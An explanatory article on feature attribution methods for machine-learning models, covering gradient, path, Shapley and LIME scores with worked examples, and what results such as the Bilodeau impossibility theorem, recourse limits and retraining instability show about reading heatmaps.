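# What feature attribution methods can and cannot reveal about model reasoning

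## How attribution methods score the parts of an input

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by dividing the credit for it among the parts of the input. These parts, called features, may be the pixels or patches of an image, the words of a sentence or the columns of a table. The method gives each feature a number, called its attribution, which is positive if the feature counted towards the output and negative if it counted against it. Overlaying colours on an image according to these numbers produces a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Most commonly used methods date from 2013 to 2017.

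The main attraction of attribution methods is that they can expose a model that gets the right answers for bad reasons. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, which got 94% of unseen posts right. The attributions for one post put much of the weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) reports a similar problem in a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they need, where the name "charles" pushed the network towards "yes or no". The paper also reports that atoms with different neighbours had identical scores in a chemistry network, and traces this to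 a flaw in the network's design.

Let $f$ be the model, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ an input with $d$ features, and $f(x)$ the number to be explained. (A classifier outputs a number for each class, and the user picks one, usually the class score before it is converted to a probability.) An attribution is a list $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ in which $\phi_i$ is the contribution of feature $i$. If the model is a weighted sum, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, few people would dispute that feature $i$ contributes $w_ix_i$. For more complicated models, "contribution" needs a definition, and methods define it differently.

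In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) sort the methods into four families, based on gradients, paths, Shapley values and perturbations, and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." Computing Shapley values also means perturbing the input, so three groups are enough to explain how the scores are produced. Some methods use the model's gradient at the input, some follow a path from a baseline to the input, and some run the model on masked copies of the input.

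### The slope at the input

The gradient is the list of the model's slopes at $x$:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The right-hand side is the rate at which the output changes when $x_i$ alone moves by a tiny amount. A single backward run through a neural network yields all the slopes at once, so this is about the cheapest attribution there is. A close relative, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

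$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

For the weighted sum above, this gives back $w_ix_i$.

Gradient scores can be misleading where a model's output levels off. A neural network is made of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the activations of the units below it and passes it through a fixed function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a one-unit network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so a gradient score gives $x$ no credit even though the output depends only on $x$. Sarpong and Commey give a smooth version, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, whose output at $x = 1$ is about 0.993 while its slope is only 0.034. In both cases the gradient correctly shows that a tiny change in $x$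 would make almost no difference, but it is a poor measure of how the output got so high.

Layer-wise relevance propagation also runs backwards through the network, but it passes down shares of the output in place of slopes. In the version that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, proposed, the output unit starts with a relevance of $f(x)$. Each unit $k$ then divides its relevance $R_k$ among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them put in:

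$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $R_{i \leftarrow k}$ is the share that goes to unit $i$, $a_i$ is its activation, $w_{ik}$ is the weight on its connection to $k$, and the sum runs over every unit $h$ that feeds $k$. A unit's own relevance is the total of the shares it receives. The relevances in each layer should add up to $f(x)$, and those of the input features are the attributions. Sarpong and Commey note that in a ReLU network without constant terms, a common variant of this rule gives exactly gradient times input.

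Because the shares follow the wiring, two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues built such a pair:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two networks agree on every input, and at $(3, 1)$ both output 1. The rule above gives the features 3/2 and −1/2 in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a basic defect. That seems right if the aim is to describe how outputs depend on inputs, but some dependence on the wiring is harder to object to if the aim is to learn how a network arrives at its answer. Bach and colleagues do point out, though, that their constraints allow several different solutions.

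Grad-CAM takes its slopes partway up the network. It is a method for convolutional networks, image models whose layers consist of feature maps, grids that record how strongly one pattern is present at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the last such layer, average the gradient of the class score over each map, and use the averages as weights:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

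$A^k_{ij}$ is the value of map $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ is the number of positions, and $L$ is the heatmap. The ReLU discards negative values, on the reasoning that they probably belong to other classes. In the networks of the time, the result was a 14 by 14 grid, stretched to the size of the picture. The heatmap shows which region favoured "tiger cat", but it is too coarse to show which details of that region did so, and its values do not add up to the output.

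### A path from a baseline

To say that a feature contributed to a model's output is to compare that output with what it would have been without the feature. The model needs some input to represent the feature's absence. That input, or set of inputs, is called the baseline and written $x'$. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image for vision models and a vector of zeros in place of each word for text models.

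Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input and collects the slopes on the way:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ is the position along the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope for feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is the change in that feature from baseline to input. Evenly spaced points usually approximate the integral to within 5% when 20 to 300 of them are used. Flat stretches near the input no longer matter much. For $1 - e^{-5x}$ with baseline 0 and input 1, the average slope is 0.993, which equals the full change in output.

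The match is no accident. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions sum to the output minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

At each point of the line, the output's rate of change is the sum, over all features, of the slope for that feature times the distance the feature travels. Adding these rates from one end to the other gives the total change, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. A second property is linearity. If a model is a weighted mixture of two others, $a f_1 + b f_2$, then each feature's score is the same mixture of its scores in $f_1$ and $f_2$. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a version for models that are sums of one-feature functions. In this version, each feature must get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

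Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the features. Any other smooth path between the baseline and the input gives scores with the same sum, usually divided differently. Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Other researchers then found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) strengthened the case with four sets of axioms, each of which singles out Integrated Gradients within a class of attribution methods. One set consists of linearity, completeness, a zero score for features that do not enter the function, and a condition that joins symmetry with monotonicity. Results like these show that the method divides the total by consistent rules, but not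 that the model divides anything up in the same way.

The user chooses the baseline, and the choice affects the scores. With a black baseline, a black pixel matches the baseline, so its score is zero even if the model recognises an animal by its dark eyes. Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average picture. Sundararajan and colleagues, who used black images, recommend a baseline that carries no signal and for which the model's output is near zero.

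### Masked copies of the input

The remaining methods replace some features with neutral values, which is called masking, and run the model again, so they need no slopes. The simplest version masks one feature at a time and records the drop in output. This can mislead when features are redundant. If either of two words would be enough to produce the output, masking only one changes nothing, so both score zero.

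Shapley values avoid this by trying each feature in every possible company. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a model, the players are the input features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, $S$ is any group that leaves out feature $i$, $|S|$ is its size, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The bracketed term is the change in output when feature $i$ joins $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ when the features are added in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when feature $i$ is added. There are $2^d$ groups to evaluate, so with more than about 20 features, software generally has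 to use a sample of them.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: completeness, a score of zero for any feature missing from the input, and consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall.

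The theorem assumes that $v$ is already defined, but defining it is hard because most models cannot run with features missing, so someone has to decide how to represent an absent feature. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's average output over all inputs that share the values of the features in $S$. Since that average is hard to estimate, many implementations instead replace the absent features with values drawn independently of the present ones. In a credit model, this can produce a twenty-year-old applicant whose bank account has been open for thirty years. The two definitions are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent, and Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state which one they used.

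LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one in the neighbourhood of $x$. It first cuts the input into pieces a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar pixels. It then makes thousands of copies with random pieces deleted or greyed out, runs the model on each, and looks for the surrogate $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \, \big( f(z) - g(z') \big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

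Each $z$ is a masked copy of the input, and $z'$ records each piece as one if it was kept and zero if it was masked. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as the copy gets less like the original, and $\Omega(g)$ penalizes complexity, in practice by capping the number of pieces in the explanation. The surrogate is usually linear, and its slopes are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", the presence or absence of patches cannot explain why.

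LIME's weights were a practical choice, and Lundberg and Lee showed that they do not produce Shapley values. Other weights do. If a copy keeps $m$ of the $d$ pieces, it needs the weight

$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{m} \, m \, (d-m)}$$

and the fit must carry no complexity penalty. The weight is infinite for the copy with everything masked and the copy with nothing masked, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly at both.

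### One product, several answers

We can see how the methods differ in a very small model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$, with input $(1, 1)$ and baseline $(0, 0)$. The output is 1 when both features are on and 0 when either is off.

When the output is $x_1 x_2$ and both features equal 1, the slope for each feature is 1, so gradient times input gives each a score of 1. Each score makes sense by itself, since setting either feature to 0 removes the whole output. But the scores sum to 2, so they cannot both be shares of an output of 1.

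Integrated Gradients averages the slope for each feature over the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The slope for $x_1$ at each point is $\alpha$, which averages 1/2 as $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, so $x_1$ scores 1/2, and so does $x_2$. Shapley values average over the two orders in which the features can be added. Adding the first feature leaves the output unchanged, because the other is still 0, and adding the second raises it by 1. Each feature is second in one of the two orders, so each again scores 1/2.

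A LIME-style fit uses four masked copies, with outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1. Suppose all four count equally. The average output is 1/2 when $x_1$ is present and 0 when it is masked, so the slope for $x_1$ is 1/2. The slope for $x_2$ is also 1/2, and the intercept that minimizes total squared error is −1/4. This surrogate predicts 3/4 at the input, where the model outputs 1, and it is also off by 1/4 on each of the other three copies. LIME's own weights would give different numbers. With the Shapley weights, the slopes stay at 1/2 and the intercept becomes 0. The surrogate is then exact at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, but it predicts 1/2 for the two copies with only one feature present, where the model outputs 0.

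Sarpong and Commey point out that if the baseline moves to $(1, 0)$, Integrated Gradients assigns 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. The model, input and output are unchanged, but only $x_2$ now differs from the baseline, so it receives the full attribution.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two numbers, at $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients gives it the entire output of 1, while Shapley values give each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", and it is hard to see what about the model could settle the choice. There is no fact about how much of the output belongs to each feature, because it comes entirely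 from their interaction, which only a score for the pair could record directly.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Several methods can each be correct by their own definition, but it is a mistake to choose among them by how good their heatmaps look. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) explains why. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it convinces people. The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning the model never used.

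Testing explanations on users does not show whether the explanations are faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fake heatmap that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking heatmaps, ignore the silly ones and make better decisions without learning anything about the model's reasons. People also cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because they would already have to understand the model to do so.

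Researchers still disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a strict definition with two conditions. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions, and the model's training must have covered the altered inputs those interventions produce. Gradients fail the first condition because a slope describes much smaller changes than the ones people care about. Masking methods fail the second because masked inputs are unlike those the model was trained on. Looser measures are widely used, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) documents that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so which explanation is rated more faithful depends partly on the measure. Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of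 degree, which may vary across tasks and inputs.

Much of the confusion over what attributions show comes from running three questions together.

Anyone with access to a model can check how changing one feature of an input affects the output by making the change. The gradient measures this effect for tiny changes, and masking a single feature measures it for one particular replacement. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values average over many other situations, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that complete and linear methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting the effect of changing a feature. Even so, Sarpong and Commey report that some published applied papers read $\phi_i$ as the change in output per unit of feature $i$.

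Asking what the model has learned to rely on means asking how training affected its behavior across many inputs. The heatmap of a single post suggested that the atheism classifier was using "Posting", but counts from the training data were needed to show where that reliance came from and how widely it was likely to extend.

Scores for individual features may not show how the model combines them. *Towards Symbolic XAI* (Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, 2024) uses the example "That was not bad", which a sentiment model correctly rates as positive. Layer-wise relevance propagation gives high scores to "not" and to "bad", but does not reveal that each word has little effect without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they have addressed neither interactions between features nor the logic of the network. The same problem arises with only two features.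 The product $x_1 x_2$ and the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ both output 1 at $(1, 1)$, and with baseline $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values score each feature 1/2 for both functions. Yet setting one feature to 0 reduces the average to 1/2 and the product to 0.

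## Whether a score predicts what happens when a feature changes

People often read attributions to decide how to act. An applicant who is denied a loan may see that income has a large positive score and conclude that a higher income would have helped. Researchers use the term "recourse" for a change that the affected person could make to get a better decision. An engineer may hope that a near-zero score for a watermark means the model would give the same output without it. Both are using a score for one input to predict the output for a slightly different input. This is safe for a weighted sum, where a feature's effect is the same everywhere. In other models it can fail even when there is only one feature, so interactions between features are not the only cause of failure.

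### Same score, opposite behaviour

Suppose a model has one feature $t$, the input is $x = 1$ and the baseline is 0. One model is simply $f(t) = t$. Another rises and then falls:

$$g(t) = \begin{cases} 3t & \text{if } t \le 2/3 \\ 4 - 3t & \text{if } t > 2/3 \end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. With only one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the difference between those outputs, so Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and every other complete method give $t$ a score of 1 in both models. But at $x = 1$, the first model's output is rising, while the second's is falling three times as steeply.

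Similar functions can mislead the engineer. The function $h(t) = \min(2t, 1)$ also gets a score of 1, although it is flat around the input, and $k(t) = \min(t, 1 - t)$ gets a score of 0, although it is falling there.

| Model | Score of $t$ | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| $g$ | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| $h$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $k$ | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

All four scores are correct by their methods' definitions. But the scores compare the input with the baseline, while the applicant and the engineer want to know about inputs close to the current one.

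### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this problem affects every complete and linear method. They treat reading the scores as a hypothesis test. The engineer's null hypothesis is that the model is constant in feature $j$ near $x$, and the alternative is that it varies by a meaningful amount. The applicant's two hypotheses are that the output falls and that it rises as the feature increases. "Near" means that feature $j$ stays within a chosen distance $\delta$ of its present value.

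A test here is any rule that takes the scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. A perfect test has 1 for both. Someone who ignores the scores and rejects with probability $p$ has a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1 - p$, so the two always sum to 1. The theorem puts every test based on a complete and linear attribution under the same limit:

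$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Both quantities are guarantees over a whole class of models, which means that each is the test's rate on the model it handles worst.

The result assumes that the class contains piecewise linear functions and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood in question. ReLU networks can easily represent piecewise linear functions. For $t \ge 0$, for example, the function $g$ is a network with two units, $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 2/3)$. Ordinary uses of these methods satisfy the condition on the baseline, since a black image is far from most photographs.

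The proof works by changing the model where the question does not look. Take a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, $f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$. By linearity, the score of feature $j$ depends on $f_j$ alone, and completeness then fixes it:

$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big]$$

Here $X_j$ is the feature's value at the baseline, and the expectation averages over the baseline inputs if there are several. Suppose we add $c\,b$ to $f_j$, where $c$ is a constant and $b$ is a piecewise linear bump that is zero within $\delta$ of $x_j$ and positive for some baseline value. The model is unchanged near $x$, but the score changes by $-c\,\mathbb{E}[b(X_j)]$, so we can produce any score by choosing $c$.

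Any behaviour near $x$ can therefore go with any score. Bumps can give identical scores to two models, one for which the null hypothesis is true and one for which it is false. Because the test's input is the same for both, it rejects with the same probability $p$, so its specificity is at most $1 - p$ and its sensitivity at most $p$. Bilodeau and colleagues write that for every model the test gets right, "there exists an equally simple model it gets wrong." Adding the model's output at $x$ to the test's input would not help, because the two models can share that too, as $f$ and $g$ do.

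The scores still sum to the difference between the model's output at $x$ and its output at the baseline, so the theorem does not imply that they are arbitrary. But this property does not justify using the scores to predict the model's output at a nearby input.

### How often the scores mislead

A guarantee that fails in the worst case may still hold up well on average, depending on which models turn up.

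The function $g$ belongs to a family of models for which we can calculate the error rate exactly. Each model rises with slope 3 until $t = c$ and falls with slope −3 afterwards, with $c$ equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The baseline is still 0 and the input is still 1. If $c$ is above 1, the model is rising at the input and the score is 3. If $c$ is below 1, the model is falling at the input, but the score is $6c - 3$, which is positive whenever $c$ is above 1/2. The score therefore has the wrong sign when $c$ is between 1/2 and 1, which is a quarter of the family.

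The score is right in three quarters of cases, while a coin toss would be right in only half. An error rate of one quarter would still be serious for someone deciding how to improve a loan application. Another family of models would give a different rate, so finding out how trained models behave requires experiments.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on real data by repeatedly training a neural network to high accuracy and computing its scores for various features. They then checked whether the model's output rose or fell as a feature increased (the recourse task) and whether it changed at all (the spurious-features task), and compared the results with what a reader would infer from the scores. They report that inferences from SHAP and Integrated Gradients had combinations of sensitivity and specificity close to those of random guessing. Their examples include recourse on a wine-quality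 dataset and spurious features on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

Accuracy alone would have made the attribution-based tests look better. If a network is flat in 80% of the features tested, someone who always answers "flat" is right 80% of the time without using the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues found that the tests were sometimes more than 50% accurate for this reason, but no more accurate than guessing.

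The experiments matter more than the proof for anyone who uses these methods on real networks, because nobody built the networks in the experiments to make the scores fail. But those networks are small by today's standards, and the two tasks are narrow. Neither task tests, for instance, whether setting a high-scoring feature to the baseline changes the output more than setting a low-scoring one to the baseline.

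### Asking the model directly

The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient because the gradient is not complete. At $x = 1$ the gradient is 1 for $f$, −3 for $g$, 0 for $h$ and −1 for $k$, which is correct in all four cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to answer questions of this sort if they are local enough, and how local they must be depends on how fast the slope can change. If the slope for a feature changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, and its absolute value at $x$ is greater than $\beta\delta$, then the slope cannot reach zero within $\delta$ of $x$, so its sign stays the same throughout that range.

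Over longer distances, the gradient can fail in the same way as the other scores. The model from the family above that peaks at $c = 1.05$ has a slope of +3 at the input, so a small enough increase in $t$ raises the output. But raising $t$ to 1.5 would lower the output from 3 to 1.8.

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to run the model on the changed inputs and look at the outputs. One extra run, at $t = 1.1$, is enough to tell $f$ from $g$. For the engineer's question, the test picks random values of the feature within $\delta$ of its present value and rejects the null hypothesis if the output ever changes. The test never raises a false alarm, because a model that is constant in the feature gives the same output every time. It can miss a real change if every random value happens to fall where the output stays the same. To limit that risk we need to know that the output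 cannot change too abruptly, by more than $L$ per unit of the feature. For a change of scale $\varepsilon$ and $n$ runs, Bilodeau and colleagues give

$$\text{specificity} = 1, \qquad \text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

The fraction is the chance that one random value falls where the change is visible. If that chance is 1 in 100, 300 runs give a sensitivity of about 95%. The formula holds when the largest change is away from the edge of the range. If the largest change is at the edge, about half of the interval where it would be visible lies outside the range, so the test needs roughly twice as many runs.

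Several hundred runs is not many compared with the usual methods, since LIME makes thousands of masked copies for a single explanation. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features vary together, because the chance that a sample falls in the relevant region shrinks exponentially with the number of features. Direct querying also requires the user to specify beforehand which feature changes, by how much, and what happens to the others. A heatmap requires none of these choices, which is a large part of its appeal and probably also a reason people interpret it in so many different ways.

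### Whether the worst case matters for trained models

The theorem covers every piecewise linear function, including absurd ones, but training produces a much smaller set of models. If those models are well behaved, a score might still reliably predict what happens when a feature changes.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, worked out when this is so for tabular data. Suppose a user knows which class of functions the model belongs to and its prediction at $x$. Many functions in the class fit this information. An explanation rules some of them out, and Günther and colleagues call it informative if this also narrows down the predictions the model could make on a random sample of other inputs. They describe this condition as necessary for a useful explanation but "by no means sufficient".

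Many explanations are uninformative unless the user also knows certain limits on the model. A gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable and that its slope can't exceed a certain size. It becomes informative when the user also knows a limit on how fast the slope can change. SHAP scores for decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, become informative only when the depth of the trees has a known limit.

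The result on trees holds for a reason similar to the bump argument in the earlier proof. SHAP scores at $x$ depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x$. A deep enough tree can enclose any finite set of other points in regions small enough to exclude all points that share a feature value with $x$. The tree's predictions at the enclosed points can then be anything, while the SHAP scores at $x$ stay the same. Collecting explanations at any finite number of additional inputs does not solve this problem.

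Günther and colleagues include a case where SHAP works best, a model that is a sum of one-feature functions. SHAP then returns exactly what each function contributes at $x$, minus that function's average. But if those functions can be deep trees, the scores, though exact at $x$, still give a reader no grounds for predicting the model's output at other inputs, even nearby ones.

These results partly support the complaint. Scores carry information about sufficiently simple models, and Günther and colleagues reject the conclusion that local explanations are useless. They point to debugging and data exploration, where an occasional wrong inference does little harm. To rely on a score for more than that, a user needs to know that the model is simple and in what respect, but explanations of a neural network's decisions seldom come with a limit on the network's curvature.

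The problem also occurs in models that are not wildly irregular. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs small models in which a single feature determines the prediction but has a SHAP score of 0. In one regression model with two features, fixing the first keeps the prediction the same whatever the value of the second. The paper also gives continuous examples, including one whose output has a limited rate of change. Because these cases are also constructed, they don't show how common the problem is. The theorem alone proves little about trained models, but the complaint is weak because the available evidence, including these examples and the experiments on trained networks, agrees with the theorem.

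Scientists often average the size of a feature's SHAP scores over a dataset and drop the features with low averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that even an average of zero, taken over the data alone, does not prove that the model ignores a feature. The paper gives an example of a model with two features, where every data point lies on a ring. The first feature scores 0 at every point on the ring, although the output clearly depends on it. This can happen because SHAP replaces absent features with values that create combinations off the ring, and the model's outputs there can cancel the feature's effect.

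The remedy is to score those combinations too. A feature's SHAP score is zero at every combination of values that the features take separately if and only if the model does not use that feature on any of those combinations. This holds even for complex models. In practice, the user shuffles each column of the data table independently before computing the scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a low average score on the shuffled table justifies dropping the feature, even when the scores come from KernelSHAP, the usual sampling approximation. This result does not conflict with the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, which is about predicting behaviour near one input from the scores at that input.

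### Recourse that changes smoothly

Instead of SHAP or Integrated Gradients, the applicant might ask for a method designed to provide recourse. Such methods exist, but *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust. Scores provide recourse if, whenever some feasible change would help the user enough, moving the features in the direction of the scores leads to such a change. They are robust if they vary continuously with the input, so that two nearly identical applicants do not receive very different advice.

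The model $f(x) = x^2$ shows why. Suppose a user can move $x$ by at most 2, wants to raise the output by at least 1, and uses the sign of the score to choose a direction. Moving left by 2 changes the output by $4 - 4x$, which is enough if $x \le 3/4$. Moving right by 2 changes it by $4 + 4x$, which is enough if $x \ge -3/4$. The score must therefore be negative below $-3/4$, where only a move to the left works, and positive above $3/4$, where only a move to the right works. Between these points either direction works, so the score can have either sign, but it can't be zero because zero gives no direction. A continuous score must pass through zero to get from negative to positive, so it fails at some point in this range.

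No method can meet both demands. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, gives a continuous score of $2x$ here. But a user at $x = 0$ gets a score of zero and might conclude that no change would work, even though any sufficiently large one would.

Fokkema and colleagues give the example of a website that rejects profile pictures if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. The model computes the squared difference between the two average brightnesses. For one rejected picture, the gradient-based methods give every pixel zero, SHAP gives every pixel a small negative value, and a version of LIME gives every pixel a large positive value. The owner could have fixed the picture by darkening the background, but following any of these attributions would leave the contrast unchanged.

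This theorem is broader than that of Bilodeau and colleagues in one respect, because it applies to every attribution method, complete or not, including one with full access to the model. It is also easier to avoid, because a method that doesn't have to be continuous can always provide recourse by finding the nearest input with a good enough output and reporting the difference. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority when it conflicts with continuity. They also suggest reporting every direction that works instead of just one, which would show a user at $x = 0$ both options. Better knowledge of the model would not remove the obstacle, because it comes from having to fit several good answers into one list of numbers.

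### Rankings that change with retraining

So far the model has stayed fixed while the input changed. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) keep the data fixed and retrain the model. They study rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of their SHAP scores, when some of the features are collinear (strongly correlated with one another). In a credit dataset, income and debt-to-income ratio might carry much the same information, and a model can reach the same accuracy by relying on either.

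Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can then have three properties at once. It cannot be faithful to each model's own scores, stable across retraining and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of features in order, and has nothing to do with scores that add up. (Their summary of the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, is a slip, since SHAP has both properties.)

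The proof is short. Suppose that income scores higher than the debt ratio in the model from one training run, and lower in the model from another. A complete ranking has to put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one of the models. The argument depends on both kinds of model occurring, and Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. When two features are interchangeable, their order can differ between two training runs up to half of the time.

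They propose training many models and averaging the scores. On synthetic data with correlated features, two single models disagreed about the order of a correlated pair in 16% to 19% of comparisons, while two averages over 25 models disagreed in 3% to 4%. Interchangeable features end up tied, so the ranking is more stable but no longer complete. But the average describes what models trained on this data tend to use. An applicant turned down by one particular model needs to know what that model used, and averaging its scores with those of 24 others would hide anything unusual about it.

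If retraining produces a model that relies on different features, faithful scores should change, so this instability is not evidence against the attribution method. *Signal or noise?* evaluated attribution methods on networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks that differed only in their random seed gave attribution maps with an average correlation of 0.52. For recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the signal should matter, the average was 0.57. All the networks performed well. The maps may differ because the scores are noisy or because the networks learned to use different parts of the heartbeat, and comparing the maps cannot show which.

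## Whether a heatmap reflects what the model learned

Suppose a network distinguishes photographs of dogs from those of cats, and the heatmap for one dog picture highlights a photographer's watermark. The network may have learned to treat the watermark as a sign of a dog, which is probably what an engineer would suspect. The output may also respond to the watermark for some other reason, or the watermark may be a bright shape with sharp edges that the method would highlight for almost any network. The engineer's suspicion is correct only if the watermark carries information about the label and the network uses it for that reason.

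| What the highlight may mean | How to check |
|---|---|
| The output responds to the watermark | Remove the watermark and run the network again |
| The watermark carries information about the label | Count how often it occurs with each label in the training data |
| The watermark stands out in the picture | See whether an edge detector, or a heatmap for an untrained network, highlights it too |

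### Suppressors

A network that responds to something unrelated to the label sounds defective, but it may be working well. A suppressor is a feature that carries no information about the label but helps a model clean up another feature that does. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) (XAI is short for explainable AI) gives a simple case with two features:

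$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

Here $z$ is the signal that determines the label, and $\eta$ is unrelated noise. Suppose one microphone picks up a voice and the traffic outside, and another picks up only the traffic. The traffic recording contains no information about the speaker's words, but subtracting it from the other recording recovers the voice exactly. Likewise, the best model is $f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = z$.

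If $z = 1$ and $\eta = 3$, the input is $(4, 3)$ and the output is 1. The slopes are 1 and −1, so gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero both give scores of 4 and −3. The suppressor's score is three times the size of the output. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists several popular methods that give importance to suppressors. In a linear model, gradient-based methods and layer-wise relevance propagation do so because their scores come from the model's weights, and a suppressor needs a nonzero weight to cancel the noise.

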